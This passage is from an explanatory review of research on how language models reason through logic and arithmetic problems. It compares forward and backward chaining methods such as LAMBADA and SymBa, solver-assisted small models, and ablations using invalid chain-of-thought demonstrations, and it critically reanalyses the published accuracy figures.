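The strategy prompts prescribe an order, but they also define facts and rules and give practical advice. The bottom-up prompt tells the model to expect three or four rounds, and the top-down prompt repeatedly warns it to keep track of "not". Isolating the effect of direction would require a prompt with all this help but no prescribed order, which the comparison did not include.

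One instruction in the top-down prompt is wrong. If the query is whether Sam does not swim, and one rule is that birds swim, the prompt tells the model to ask instead whether Sam is not a bird. This replacement works only if nothing except birds can swim, but fish swim too. A model that follows the instruction can reach a false conclusion when several rules concern the same property. The instruction may have caused some of GPT-3.5's trouble with this prompt.

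### Whether the responses followed the prescribed order

The September 2025 paper reports procedure-following for each strategy, as a percentage.

| Model | Bottom-up | Top-down | Magic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 56 | 45 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 94 | 45.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 97.3 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.7 | 72 | 94 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 96.3 | 79.3 | 93 |
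| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 100 | 96.7 | not reported |

McGinness and Baumgartner describe these as shares of the correct answers, but the numbers fit shares of all responses. GPT-4 got 296 top-down problems right, and no whole number out of 296 gives 45.7%, while 137 out of 300 does. The difference is negligible for GPT-4 but matters for GPT-3.5, which got many answers wrong.

The check ignores everything between the required steps, including extra remarks, repetitions and wrong turns, so GPT-4's score of 45.7% is low for such a lenient test. GPT-4 wrote all the necessary steps in 96% of its top-down responses, but in about half of its responses the complete set of steps was out of order.

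GPT-4 made 4 mistakes on the 300 top-down problems, so at least 159 of the 163 responses that broke the prescribed order still reached the right answer. Its 98.7% accuracy is therefore no evidence that reasoning backward helps. The gain could have come from the definitions, the warnings about "not", or restating the problem.

McGinness and Baumgartner suggest two reasons why the top-down order is difficult for models. Bottom-up reasoning produces a new fact at every step, and each fact stays in the text for later steps to use. Top-down reasoning may reach a dead end, and the model then has to go back and keep track of which rules it has tried. Backtracking should be only a mild difficulty on these problems because they have few dead ends.

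GPT-4 passed the magic set check 96.3% of the time but the check for a backward pass alone only 45.7% of the time. This is puzzling because a magic set response has to contain a backward pass followed by a forward one. Perhaps the instruction to collect sub-goals in a list led GPT-4 to write the backward pass more explicitly. The magic set check may also have been more lenient in practice.

McGinness and Baumgartner's earlier results were different. They found that the models reproduced the magic set strategy less well than the others, and that Claude 3 Opus did not follow the bottom-up order because it consistently wrote the rules before the facts. In the September 2025 paper, the same model follows that order 96.3% of the time. McGinness and Baumgartner had changed how they detected steps between the two papers. The earlier method relied mainly on spaCy, a program that analyses grammar,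 to turn sentences into standard statements. For the later one, they used 118 hand-written text patterns and read 835 responses themselves. The later figures are probably more reliable, but a result that depends so much on the detection method is not very precise.

The rise in top-down procedure-following is too large to dismiss because of such doubts. The rate was 45% to 48% in the three 2023 models, 68% to 79% in the 2024 models, and 96.7% in DeepSeek R1. Newer models can reason backward when prompted to, at least over a few hops.

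### Complete steps and right answers

In *Steamroller Problems*, McGinness and Baumgartner pooled each model's responses to the three strategy prompts and measured the correlation between including all the necessary steps and reaching the right answer. The correlation was below 0.3 for every model and close to zero for half of them, which they called alarming. For the 2024 models, they found a weak but positive correlation and took this as a sign of progress.

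The near-zero correlations are less worrying than they appear. GPT-4 got only 33 of its 888 pooled answers wrong, so its correlation depends on those few failures. Mistakes in detecting steps also weaken any correlation. In the same paper, McGinness and Baumgartner also measured what share of the facts in the correct proof each response contained. For almost every combination of model and prompt, the average share was higher when the answer was right. Gemini Pro's one-shot responses contained 75% of the facts on average when the answer was right and 39% when it was wrong. For GPT-4, the shares were 90% and 67%.

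Complete steps did not guarantee a right answer. According to the September 2025 paper, 91.7% of GPT-4's zero-shot responses contained every necessary step, but only 75% of its answers were right. If the percentages are shares of all responses, at least 50 of the 300 responses contained every necessary step but were marked wrong. Either GPT-4 drew the wrong conclusion from the right steps, or its answers were misread during scoring. Either way, an inability to find the proof probably does not explain its poor zero-shot score.

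A scoring problem is the more likely explanation for Gemini Pro, the third model of 2023. Both earlier papers report a zero-shot accuracy of 62%. The September 2025 paper reports 40.7%, worse than guessing by its own standard, and does not explain the change. All three papers give the same average response length, 288 tokens, so McGinness and Baumgartner apparently rescored the same responses. Their assessment of the model's reasoning steps changed even more. In *Steamroller Problems*, right answers contained on average 41% of the necessary facts, and wrong answers 29%. In the September 2025 paper, 88% of the responses count as complete. Neither zero-shot accuracy figure for Gemini Pro is safe to use in a comparison.

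### The 2024 verdict that reasoning had stalled

McGinness and Baumgartner based their verdict on comparing GPT-4 with the three newer models. The newer models did significantly better only with the direct and zero-shot prompts, and had no clear advantage once GPT-4 was given an example or a strategy to work from. Because GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus wrote about 300 tokens in reply to a direct prompt, McGinness and Baumgartner attributed the improvement to training that made step-by-step answers automatic, or to hidden instructions.

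The evidence that hidden instructions cause the long answers is mixed. The paper reprints the instructions Anthropic had published for two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was instructed to think through logic problems step by step before answering. The instructions for Claude 3 Opus, the model in the main results, don't include this, so training is the better explanation for its long answers.

The benchmark also left little room for progress. GPT-4 had already scored between 94% and 98.7% with the four longest prompts. To beat 95% by two standard errors on 300 problems, a model needs to score about 98%. Llama 3.1 just reached this with the bottom-up prompt, at 98.3%, though GPT-4 had done as well with the top-down prompt. The results could be explained equally well by models that had stopped improving or by models that had become too good for the test to measure their improvement.

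OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In a footnote, McGinness and Baumgartner took its long hidden chain of thought as further evidence that future gains would come from prompt engineering. A year later they repeated that reasoning had seemed to stall in 2024, but they described the move to reasoning models as a paradigm shift and credited the new models' near-perfect scores to training. The new models were at most 1.3 points more accurate than GPT-4 with its best prompt. The change was clearer when the models had no help from the prompt, as DeepSeek R1 wrote every necessary step in 99% of its responses to the direct prompt, compared with 1% for GPT-4.

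### Small models with a logic solver

Reasoning models use many of their tokens for deductions that an ordinary program could make almost instantly. McGinness and Baumgartner therefore tried using a language model only to translate each problem, and left the deduction to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. They ran three small open models, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Falcon 3 (10 billion), on a single consumer graphics card.

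The model rewrites each premise in a fixed form, such as "For all x, if x is a Brimp, then x is a Tovel", and marks the query with question marks. An ordinary parser turns this into input for Z3. If the premises prove that Nell is dorsy, adding "Nell is not dorsy" creates a contradiction, and Z3 reports that the statements cannot all be true.

In one version of the experiment, Z3 ran twice, once with the query and once with its negation. A correct translation should produce a contradiction in exactly one of the two runs. If neither run produces one, the translation has probably lost a premise. If both do, the translated premises contradict each other. In either case, the model received the original problem again with a request to correct its translation. The check can miss some errors, such as a "not" dropped from the rule that decides the answer, which can lead Z3 to return a definite but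 wrong verdict.

Running a model takes roughly 2Nn arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters it uses for each token and n is the total number of tokens in the prompt and the response. McGinness and Baumgartner compared this estimate with a detailed calculation and found it accurate to within 10%. They could calculate the number of operations only for open models, because the developers of the other models do not publish model sizes.

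| System | Total tokens | Operations (trillions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, direct | 216 | 173 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, bottom-up | 945 | 763 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, direct | 1,928 | 148 | 94.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, bottom-up | 2,531 | 195 | 97 |
| Phi-4 with Z3, three examples and repair | 1,899 | 53 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 with Z3, three examples and repair | 1,900 | 42 | 100 |
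| Falcon 3 with Z3, three examples and repair | 1,941 | 38 | 99.7 |
| Phi-4 with Z3, one example and repair | 1,281 | 36 | 99.7 |

Gemma 3 with Z3 got every answer right with about a fifth of the computation that DeepSeek R1 used with the bottom-up prompt. Z3 accounted for almost none of that computation, using 300 to 400 milliseconds of processor time per problem. Nearly all of that time went to starting up and reading the input, and solving the problem took at most 10 milliseconds.

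The saving came more from smaller models than from shorter text. Phi-4 with three examples processed almost as many tokens as DeepSeek R1 did with a direct prompt, because the translation instructions were long. Phi-4 needed less computation because it used 14 billion parameters for each token, while DeepSeek R1 used 37 billion of its 671 billion. McGinness and Baumgartner did not report how the small models performed without Z3, so the experiment does not show how much the solver improved accuracy.

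PrOntoQA also suits this method unusually well. Saparov and He wrote a parser that can turn its template sentences into logic without a language model. The translation prompt lists mistakes from earlier attempts at such sentences. When McGinness and Baumgartner replaced the vocabulary, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 still scored at least 99.3%, but Falcon 3 dropped from 99.7% to 93.0%. Problems in ordinary prose would be a harder test, because a translator must decide what a sentence means before formalising it.

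## Reasoning forward from the facts or backward from the question

How much computation a proof search takes depends on how many choices there are at each step. Some sets of rules leave few choices when the search starts from the facts, and others when it starts from the question.

### The cost of each direction

Suppose a forward search starts from one fact, every fact triggers three rules, and each rule adds a new fact. The search produces 3 new facts in the first hop, 9 in the second, 27 in the third and 81 in the fourth. If the conclusion is one of those 81, a search that finishes each hop before starting the next needs 80 rule applications on average to reach it, and at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. Suppose also that only one rule leads to the conclusion, only one leads to that rule's condition, and so on back to the starting fact. A backward search then needs four rule applications. With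 b rules per fact and d hops, the forward search needs up to b + b² + … + bᵈ applications and the backward search needs d.

The advantage reverses when each fact triggers only one rule but three rules lead to each goal. The forward search then takes 4 steps and the backward search up to 120. Everyday classifications often have this structure. To find out whether a particular cat is an animal, one can go from cat to mammal to vertebrate to animal. Starting from "animal" means considering vertebrates, insects, molluscs and every other kind of animal, then every kind of vertebrate, before reaching cats.

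These counts assume far larger problems than PrOntoQA's, since in this example a search can make 120 different rule applications only if the problem contains 120 rules.

A backward search also has more to keep track of, as McGinness and Baumgartner noted of top-down prompts. *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017) divides the search between two functions. The "or" function looks for a rule that proves the goal, and the "and" function checks that all of the rule's conditions hold. *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023), a survey of systems that combine neural networks with logic, describes backward reasoning as harder to implement than forward reasoning.

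### How LAMBADA works backward

LAMBADA's program runs the search and calls a language model for four kinds of small task, each with its own few-shot prompt. Given the goal "Nell is dorsy", the program would take these steps.

1. **Fact check.** The model picks the fact most relevant to the goal and judges whether it proves the goal, disproves it or does neither. If it does neither, the program removes that fact and the model tries once more. "Nell is a brimp" doesn't settle whether Nell is dorsy, so the search continues.
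2. **Depth limit.** If the search has used up its allowed number of hops, the program returns "unknown". The Nell proof needs a limit of at least three.
3. **Rule selection.** The model writes down what each rule concludes and picks the rules whose conclusion concerns the goal. Here it should pick "Every quandle is dorsy" and "No skeff is dorsy". The program tries shorter rules first, since they tend to have fewer conditions.
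4. **Goal decomposition.** The model turns the conditions of a rule into new goals. If the program starts with the skeff rule, the new goal is "Nell is a skeff", and the program returns to the fact check with one hop fewer. No fact or rule makes anything a skeff, so this goal comes back as "unknown". The program then moves on to the quandle rule and the goal "Nell is a quandle".
5. **Sign agreement.** Once the program has proved all the conditions of a rule, the model checks whether the rule and the goal both affirm or both deny the property. The quandle rule and the goal both affirm "dorsy", so the result is "proved". With the rule "No quandle is dorsy", it would be "disproved".

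If none of the selected rules works, the program returns "unknown". It stores earlier results to avoid repeating model calls, and it abandons a branch when a goal repeats on the same path.

Kazemi and colleagues print one search in which the first rule requires Dave to be nice and kind. Trying to prove that Dave is nice eventually leads back to the same goal, so the program drops that rule and succeeds with a longer one. In the failed branch, it had also abandoned "Dave is cold" at the depth limit, but it later proved the same statement in a branch with more hops left. "Unknown" can therefore mean that the search reached its depth limit.

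### LAMBADA's accuracy and proofs

Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA with the largest PaLM model and compared it with few-shot chain of thought and with Selection-Inference, an earlier forward-chaining method. Selection-Inference also calls a language model repeatedly. In each round, one call selects facts and rules, the next draws a conclusion from them, and the program adds that conclusion to the list of facts.

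Besides PrOntoQA, they used ProofWriter, a set of artificial problems about the properties of people and animals, and ParaRules, a version of ProofWriter that crowdworkers had reworded into more natural English. The table gives LAMBADA's relative gains in accuracy, so a 44% gain would raise a score of 50% to 72%.

| Test | Gain over chain of thought | Gain over Selection-Inference |
|---|---|---|
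| ProofWriter with "unknown" as a possible answer, up to five hops | 44% | 56% |
| PrOntoQA, five hops | 37% | 113% |
| ParaRules | 43% | not tested |

Chain of thought had particular trouble with questions whose answer was "unknown". Without a proof to write out, the model has no natural series of steps to follow to that answer. A backward search, by contrast, can stop when no rule applies to any remaining goal.

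When Kazemi and colleagues removed the "unknown" questions from ProofWriter, chain of thought became competitive, and its accuracy hardly fell as proofs grew longer. They read 50 chain-of-thought proofs from the hardest set, all of which had reached correct answers. Only 28% were valid, and in 48% the main error was an invented fact or rule. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly valid.

A model could use patterns in the data to reach the right answer without completing a proof. When the "unknown" questions were left out, goals that contained "not" were mostly false and the others mostly true. In 9.2% of the problems that needed at least one hop, the goal was the conclusion of some rule, and in 98.9% of those the goal was provable. LAMBADA made these shortcuts harder to use because it split the work into separate calls, most of which did not involve predicting the final answer.

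Kazemi and colleagues conclude from the comparison with Selection-Inference that backward chaining is the better choice. They explain that forward chaining has to find the right combination of facts and rules, which becomes harder as new facts are added. Their example has seven statements about Anne and five rules for concluding that Anne is white, each with two conditions. Pairing any two statements with any rule gives 21 × 5 = 105 combinations. But an ordinary forward-chaining program takes each rule in turn and looks for its conditions among the facts, so it doesn't try every combination. The difficulty comes from asking a language model to select a combination, which forward chaining itself doesn't require.

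Other weaknesses of Selection-Inference seem to come from its design. In a sample of ProofWriter problems where it missed an existing proof, only 29% of its attempts consisted of five different inferences, and 7% repeated a single inference five times. A program could prevent this repetition by rejecting facts already on the list. On PrOntoQA, its later inferences were less likely than its earlier ones to belong to the proof, which Kazemi and colleagues attribute to the growing list of facts. But the list had grown by only four statements by the fifth inference. The analysis also covered only failed proofs, and an early wrong turn makes it harder for later inferences to belong to the proof. The experiment is good evidence that LAMBADA works better than Selection-Inference, but weaker evidence that reasoning backward works better than reasoning forward.

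LAMBADA made 3.8 times fewer model calls than Selection-Inference on one-hop problems and 11.8 times fewer on the deepest ones, though it still made many more than chain of thought. It needed a large model. With the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, fact checking and rule selection, which both require comparing the goal with many statements at once, became much less accurate. With the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell on all four tasks, in some cases almost to chance.

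### What SymBa adds

Lee and Hwang (2024), in *SymBa*, argue that LAMBADA is incomplete because it lacks part of SLD resolution, a backward-chaining algorithm for logic programs that Robert Kowalski described in 1974.

Their rule "If someone is young and round, Charlie is cold" requires the same person to be both young and round. If Alan is young and Bob is both young and round, SLD resolution first looks for a young person. If it finds Alan, it must then check that Alan is also round. Carrying the name from one condition to the next is called binding propagation. No fact makes Alan round, so the algorithm goes back and tries Bob, which is called backtracking.

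LAMBADA backtracks between rules but treats the two conditions separately, so it can accept Alan as the young person and Bob as the round one. The answer is right here, but LAMBADA could give the same answer if Bob were not young. For similar reasons, it cannot pass a calculated number back to the original question, so it cannot do arithmetic. The original experiments contained no problems of these kinds, so the criticism limits where LAMBADA can be used but does not undermine its earlier scores.

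SymBa uses an SLD solver to control the proof. The solver starts with an empty database and fails to prove the goal. It then calls the language model, which searches the text for a fact or rule that could help and translates it into logical notation. The solver accepts the translation only if the notation is correct and the conclusion matches the goal, then tries again. In the Nell example, the model would supply the rule about quandles, the solver would set "Nell is a quandle" as the next goal, and the process would repeat. The solver records every goal, every name and every alternative still to try.

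The table shows accuracy with GPT-4 Turbo. Birds-Electricity has logic problems about birds and circuits, and CLUTRR has questions about whether a family relationship follows from a story. The last two rows show versions of SymBa, each with one ability removed.

| Method | ProofWriter | Birds-Electricity | CLUTRR | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most prompting | 71.5 | 88.2 | 81.5 | 60.6 |
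| LAMBADA | 69.7 | 83.4 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| SymBa | 79.8 | 94.4 | 84.3 | 63.8 |
| SymBa without backtracking | 76.3 | 82.9 | 69.8 | 62.0 |
| SymBa without binding propagation | 80.5 | 92.2 | 68.3 | 0.0 |

On PrOntoQA, where a proof concerns a single individual and each rule has one condition, LAMBADA scored 96.0% and SymBa 96.3%. Binding propagation mattered for family relationships and arithmetic, but removing it did no harm on ProofWriter. SymBa's lead over LAMBADA on ProofWriter came from proofs that involve negation, where SymBa scored 72.2% and LAMBADA 4.7%. LAMBADA scored higher on provable questions without negation, with 73.2% to SymBa's 59.6%. However, LAMBADA's scores on the different question types average about 62%, which doesn't match its overall 69.7%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

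Lee and Hwang also checked 30 proofs for each method and dataset, all with correct answers. On CLUTRR, every SymBa proof was sound, compared with 47% for least-to-most prompting and 13% for LAMBADA. In one case, LAMBADA concluded that Danielle is Harry's niece because she is somebody's daughter and he is somebody's brother, without checking that both were related to the same person.

LAMBADA cost $222 and took 24 hours to run on 300 ProofWriter problems. SymBa cost $27 and took a little over an hour, because the solver does much of the work that LAMBADA gives to the model. Chain of thought cost $8. Lee and Hwang warn that a simple backward search could still become expensive when a problem contains very many facts, as when answering questions from a large database.

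### Least-to-most prompting

Least-to-most prompting uses both directions. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2023) describes it as top-down decomposition followed by bottom-up solution. The model first breaks the question into simpler ones, guided by demonstrations. It then answers these in order, starting with the easiest, and each answer stays in the prompt for later questions.

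One task was to join the last letters of a list of words. Given "river, stone, cloud", a model using least-to-most prompting first lists the shorter problem "river, stone" and then the full list. It solves the shorter one to get "re", then adds the "d" of "cloud" to get "red". The demonstrations used lists of two or three words, and the test lists had up to twelve. With four words, a GPT-3 model scored 94.0% with least-to-most prompting and 84.2% with chain of thought. With twelve words, the scores were 74.0% and 31.8%. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight demonstrations raised its twelve-word score only to 38.4%.

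The largest gain came on SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On commands requiring longer sequences than those in the standard training examples, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 99.7%. On GSM8K, it rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy on GSM8K problems with five or more steps rose from 39.1% to 45.2%, but accuracy on two-step problems fell slightly.

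These tasks differ in how easily they break into parts. Splitting a list of words is mechanical, but finding the right intermediate questions is often the main difficulty in a mathematics problem. Zhou and colleagues found that when they wrote the decomposition by hand, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed.

A list of sub-questions written at the start is also hard to revise. In the example about Charlie, a model that has written a sub-question about Alan has no instruction to go back and write one about Bob. In Lee and Hwang's tests on ProofWriter questions with no proof either way, least-to-most prompting was right 65.6% of the time, while LAMBADA and SymBa both scored above 97%.

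### Why backward programs and backward prompts give different results

A model that reasons backward in a single response has to do all the bookkeeping that LAMBADA's program does, and its only record is the text it has written so far.

Kazemi and colleagues rewrote their chain-of-thought demonstrations so that the proofs ran from the goal to the facts. Accuracy on ProofWriter changed little overall, falling slightly when "unknown" was a possible answer and rising slightly when it wasn't. But the model's proofs were valid much less often than those written forward, so it may have relied more on shortcuts. The backward order alone was not enough to reproduce LAMBADA's results.

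This fits GPT-4's behaviour under McGinness and Baumgartner's top-down prompt, where it nearly always answered correctly but kept to the backward order less than half the time. It also fits the SymBa experiment, where the score on CLUTRR fell by 14.5 points without backtracking. A program needs only a list of untried options to backtrack, but a model has to recover those options from its own text.

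Programs have other advantages. LAMBADA used about 33 times as many tokens as chain of thought in Lee and Hwang's tests, and each of its calls handled a simpler task. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of direction. In its system, a language model works back from the conclusion toward the premises, with a separate check on its steps. The paper compares this system with a forward version that kept the same check. With GPT-4, the backward version scored 5.7 points higher on average across five datasets, and 8.2 points higher on ProofWriter. The forward version used ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, so some of this gain may come from the backward version's more structured procedure.

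The benefit was smaller on easy problems with a reasoning model. With DeepSeek R1, the full system scored 99.7% on PrOntoQA, compared with 99.6% for ordinary chain of thought. The gap was larger on ProofWriter (92.3% to 86.3%) and on a set of law-school admission puzzles (86.5% to 76.9%). These figures are for the whole system, including its partial translation into logic.

### Training on steps in different orders

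A model may rarely have seen the order of steps it is prompted to use. Training can make that order familiar, which allows a fairer comparison. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems whose solutions came in one of three orders. Suppose that a = 2, b = 3a, c = b + 4, d = 2c and e = d − 1, and the problem is to find e.

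| Order | Written solution |
|---|---|
| Forward | b = 6, c = 10, d = 20, e = 19 |
| Backward | e = d − 1 = 2c − 1 = 2b + 7 = 6a + 7 = 19 |
| Hierarchical | c = 10 from the first half; e = 2c − 1 from the second half; together, e = 19 |

The training problems had 8 or 16 operations and the hardest test problems had 128. The problem statements came in random order with irrelevant quantities mixed in, so the text did not favour forward solutions. Models trained on forward or backward solutions learned to solve longer problems, though the backward ones needed more training examples, but models trained on hierarchical solutions did not. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical order is harder because the model must keep track of several partial results at once, while the other two orders pass a single value or expression from step to step.

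They also suggest that backward solutions need more examples because such text is less common in the models' earlier training. Another possible reason is that each backward step has to simplify an algebraic expression, while a forward step only computes a number. The experiment shows that models can learn to write backward chains. But each quantity depends on just one other, so the experiment involves almost no search and doesn't test cases where backward reasoning should save work.

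Steps can also be reordered without reversing the direction of the reasoning, because two steps of a proof that don't depend on each other can come in either order. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* used GPT-4o-mini to write proofs for three logic datasets and identify which steps relied on which, then shuffled the steps, keeping each one after those it relied on. Adding these shuffled proofs to the training data raised the average accuracy of three models by 1.7 to 3.0 points on the original problems. With the premises shuffled too, the gains were 1.4 to 4.6 points. One model, Llama 2 13B, got worse on one of the datasets. The shuffled proofs were added to the originals, so some of the gain may come from having more training examples.

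Addition is naturally calculated from the last digit to the first, but the answer is usually written from the first digit to the last. Changing one digit at the end of a problem can change the whole answer. For example, 4,998 + 5,001 is 9,999, but 4,998 + 5,002 is 10,000. A model that writes the sum from left to right therefore has to work out every carry before it produces the first digit. If it writes the digits in reverse, each one depends only on two digits of the problem and the carry from the previous step. Nye and colleagues used this order in their scratchpads and included the carries. A transformer can in principle add numbers in parallel and write the answer from left to right, but this requires more computation in a single pass.

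### Putting the answer first

In the models that Wei and colleagues tested, chain-of-thought demonstrations gave no benefit when the reasoning came after the answer. The prompts still contained the same worked explanations, so the benefit could not have come just from their presence or from any relevant knowledge they activated.

An explanation that follows the answer can still be useful during training, because learning to write it changes the same weights that produce the answer. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that turn camera images and instructions into driving decisions or robot movements. Some models learned to reason before acting, while others learned to choose the action and then explain it.

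The models that acted first did better than those that reasoned first in both driving and robotics. They also outperformed models that had learned to act without any reasoning. Neither of these two groups has written any reasoning when it chooses an action, so the difference between them must come from training. Reasoning before acting helped weaker models but either made no difference to stronger ones or harmed them.

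One possible cause is a mismatch between training and use. A model trained to reason first learns to choose actions after reading correct reasoning from the training data, but in use it has to rely on its own reasoning, which may contain mistakes. The actions depended heavily on the reasoning. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with incorrect reasoning, one model's navigation score fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. Models that acted first appeared to rely more on the images, because their confidence in the correct action dropped further when a black frame replaced the picture. Since the two groups also differed in training, Lin and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a clean test of order.

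Written steps are most useful for serial calculation, and choosing a direction from an image may involve little of it. The arithmetic problems used by Matsutani and colleagues are almost entirely serial calculation. In one experiment, they trained a model to give only the answers to such problems, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, but its results did not improve. Models that had first learned to write steps did improve, even when those steps combined two operations and the new problems required one of the operations on its own.

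## What happens when the steps are wrong, irrelevant or meaningless

Demonstrations with worked steps differ from those that give only an answer in several ways that could explain a gain in accuracy. The steps are correct, relevant to the question and sensibly ordered, and they encourage the model to write a longer response. Researchers test these explanations with ablations, in which they spoil one property of the demonstrations, keep the others, and measure how much of the gain remains. If most of it remains, that property was not the main reason the demonstrations worked.

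### Invalid and irrelevant demonstrations

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the eight arithmetic demonstrations of Wei and colleagues with invalid reasoning. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. The original solution computes 32 + 42 = 74 and then 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version computes 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39. The first subtraction is correct but useless, and the 6 appears in neither the problem nor the earlier steps, yet the final answer is still right.

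Other versions kept the original calculations but shuffled the numbers and phrases into an impossible order, or replaced the solution with one about the length of a woman's hair. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training that included step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems.

| Model | Answers only | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Shuffled steps | Irrelevant steps |
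|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

When the demonstrations contained invalid steps, the older InstructGPT model kept 73% of the gain it got from valid ones. Wang and colleagues emphasise that it kept over 80% of its score, but the share of the gain is a better measure because the model already scored 15.4% without steps. The loss is too large to be chance. Of the 196 problems that the model solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 134 with the valid demonstrations and 62 with the invalid ones. Validity therefore mattered to this model, though less than order or relevance.

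Irrelevant steps eliminated the gain in every model except Flan-PaLM. However, this version also changed the final answer. The invalid solution about Leah ends with the correct answer, 39, while the irrelevant one ends with 21, which is wrong for her question. Another version allows a cleaner comparison because its solution is about hair but keeps Leah's numbers and the correct answer. The older InstructGPT model scored 32.8% with it, so an irrelevant story lowered the score by about 16 points even when the example answers were correct.

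Wang and colleagues also read the model's responses. When the demonstrations were invalid, nearly all the right answers came after sound reasoning that looked nothing like the demonstrations. When they were irrelevant, 15 of the 20 responses checked turned to unrelated stories, such as ones about cats and dogs or passengers on buses. Accuracy thus depended more on what the demonstrations led the model to write than on whether they were correct.

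Critics objected that such findings came from a few fairly easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They wrote three illogical demonstrations per task. One reaches the correct answer for "not ((not not True))", which is false, through two errors that cancel out. It first reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives, then repeats the mistake with the remaining "not".

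Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, did best on average with logically valid demonstrations. It did almost as well with illogical ones, and worse with demonstrations that gave only answers. Results varied widely between tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model. They compared final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether Codex's own steps were sound.

They also found that demonstrations in an earlier study already contained mistakes on at least three tasks. In one demonstration, −41 becomes −61 halfway through a multiplication, but the product is still correct, 123. Some of the published gains credited to valid demonstrations therefore came from demonstrations with errors.

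### Symbols, equations and wording

*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) divides demonstrations differently, into symbols (such as the numbers in a word problem), patterns (such as its equations) and the surrounding text. In one demonstration, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. The table shows how changes to the demonstrations affected the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's performance on GSM8K.

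| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary worked steps | 27.4 |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7 |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
| Sentences in unusual word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2 |
| Text without equations | 21.5 |
| People and objects that don't match the question | 16.6 |
| Equations without text | 10.0 |
| No steps | 10.1 |

Wrong equations in the demonstrations did little harm, but equations with no text around them were useless. When the demonstrations had no text, the model tended to combine the numbers in the question without working out what they meant. Asked how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have, it added 5, 2 and 10 and answered 17. With ordinary demonstrations, it wrote out facts that the question leaves out, that dogs and cats have four legs and birds have two, and answered 48.

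Errors in the demonstrations did lower accuracy on a task that asks whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The steps name the athlete's sport and the sport the activity belongs to, and the sentence is plausible if the two match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put wrong sports into the demonstrations, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, below the 71.1% reached without steps. A wrong sport can break the rule that connects the steps to the answer, whereas a wrong sum in a word problem leaves the method for solving it intact. The result was slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that the model may have learned a false rule.

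Sorting a list of numbers showed the opposite effect. Demonstrations with mistakes in the order scored 64.8%, and correct ones scored 60.6%. Correct demonstrations with larger numbers scored 80.0%. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh think the larger numbers made it clearer that the task was to sort, because the original demonstrations just counted from 1 to 9.

### Demonstrations that label their mistakes

The invalid demonstrations above presented their errors as correct. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, instead gave the model a correct explanation followed by one labelled as wrong. In their example, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The correct explanation computes 3 × 2 = 6 pages, 6 × 2 = 12 pages a week and 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year. The wrong one contains the same equations in a scrambled order and concludes that he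 writes 12 pages a year. A program can produce such errors by shuffling the numbers and equations in a correct solution.

With four demonstrations of this kind, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts, it rose from 40.8% to 56.8%. Chia and colleagues suggest that the model learns which mistakes to avoid.

The paper's comparison of different errors makes this explanation less convincing. On GSM8K, every type of error tested helped, with scores from 76.0% to 80.2%. The highest score came from wrong explanations that told an unrelated story, a mistake the model would rarely make after ordinary demonstrations. Each contrastive demonstration also contains two explanations instead of one, so the extra text may have helped. On two of the other arithmetic datasets, ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations did worse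 than demonstrations with answers only (67.2% against 69.3%, and 70.8% against 75.8%), so the contrastive prompt's gains of about 14 points on those datasets may partly reflect a weak ordinary prompt.

### What the demonstrations contribute

Wang and colleagues conclude that models mostly learn to reason during training, and that demonstrations show them what kind of output to produce. The Flan-PaLM results fit this well, because the model's accuracy roughly tripled with any demonstration that contained steps, regardless of what the steps were. The large gain that Kojima and colleagues got from a single sentence, without demonstrations, also supports their conclusion.
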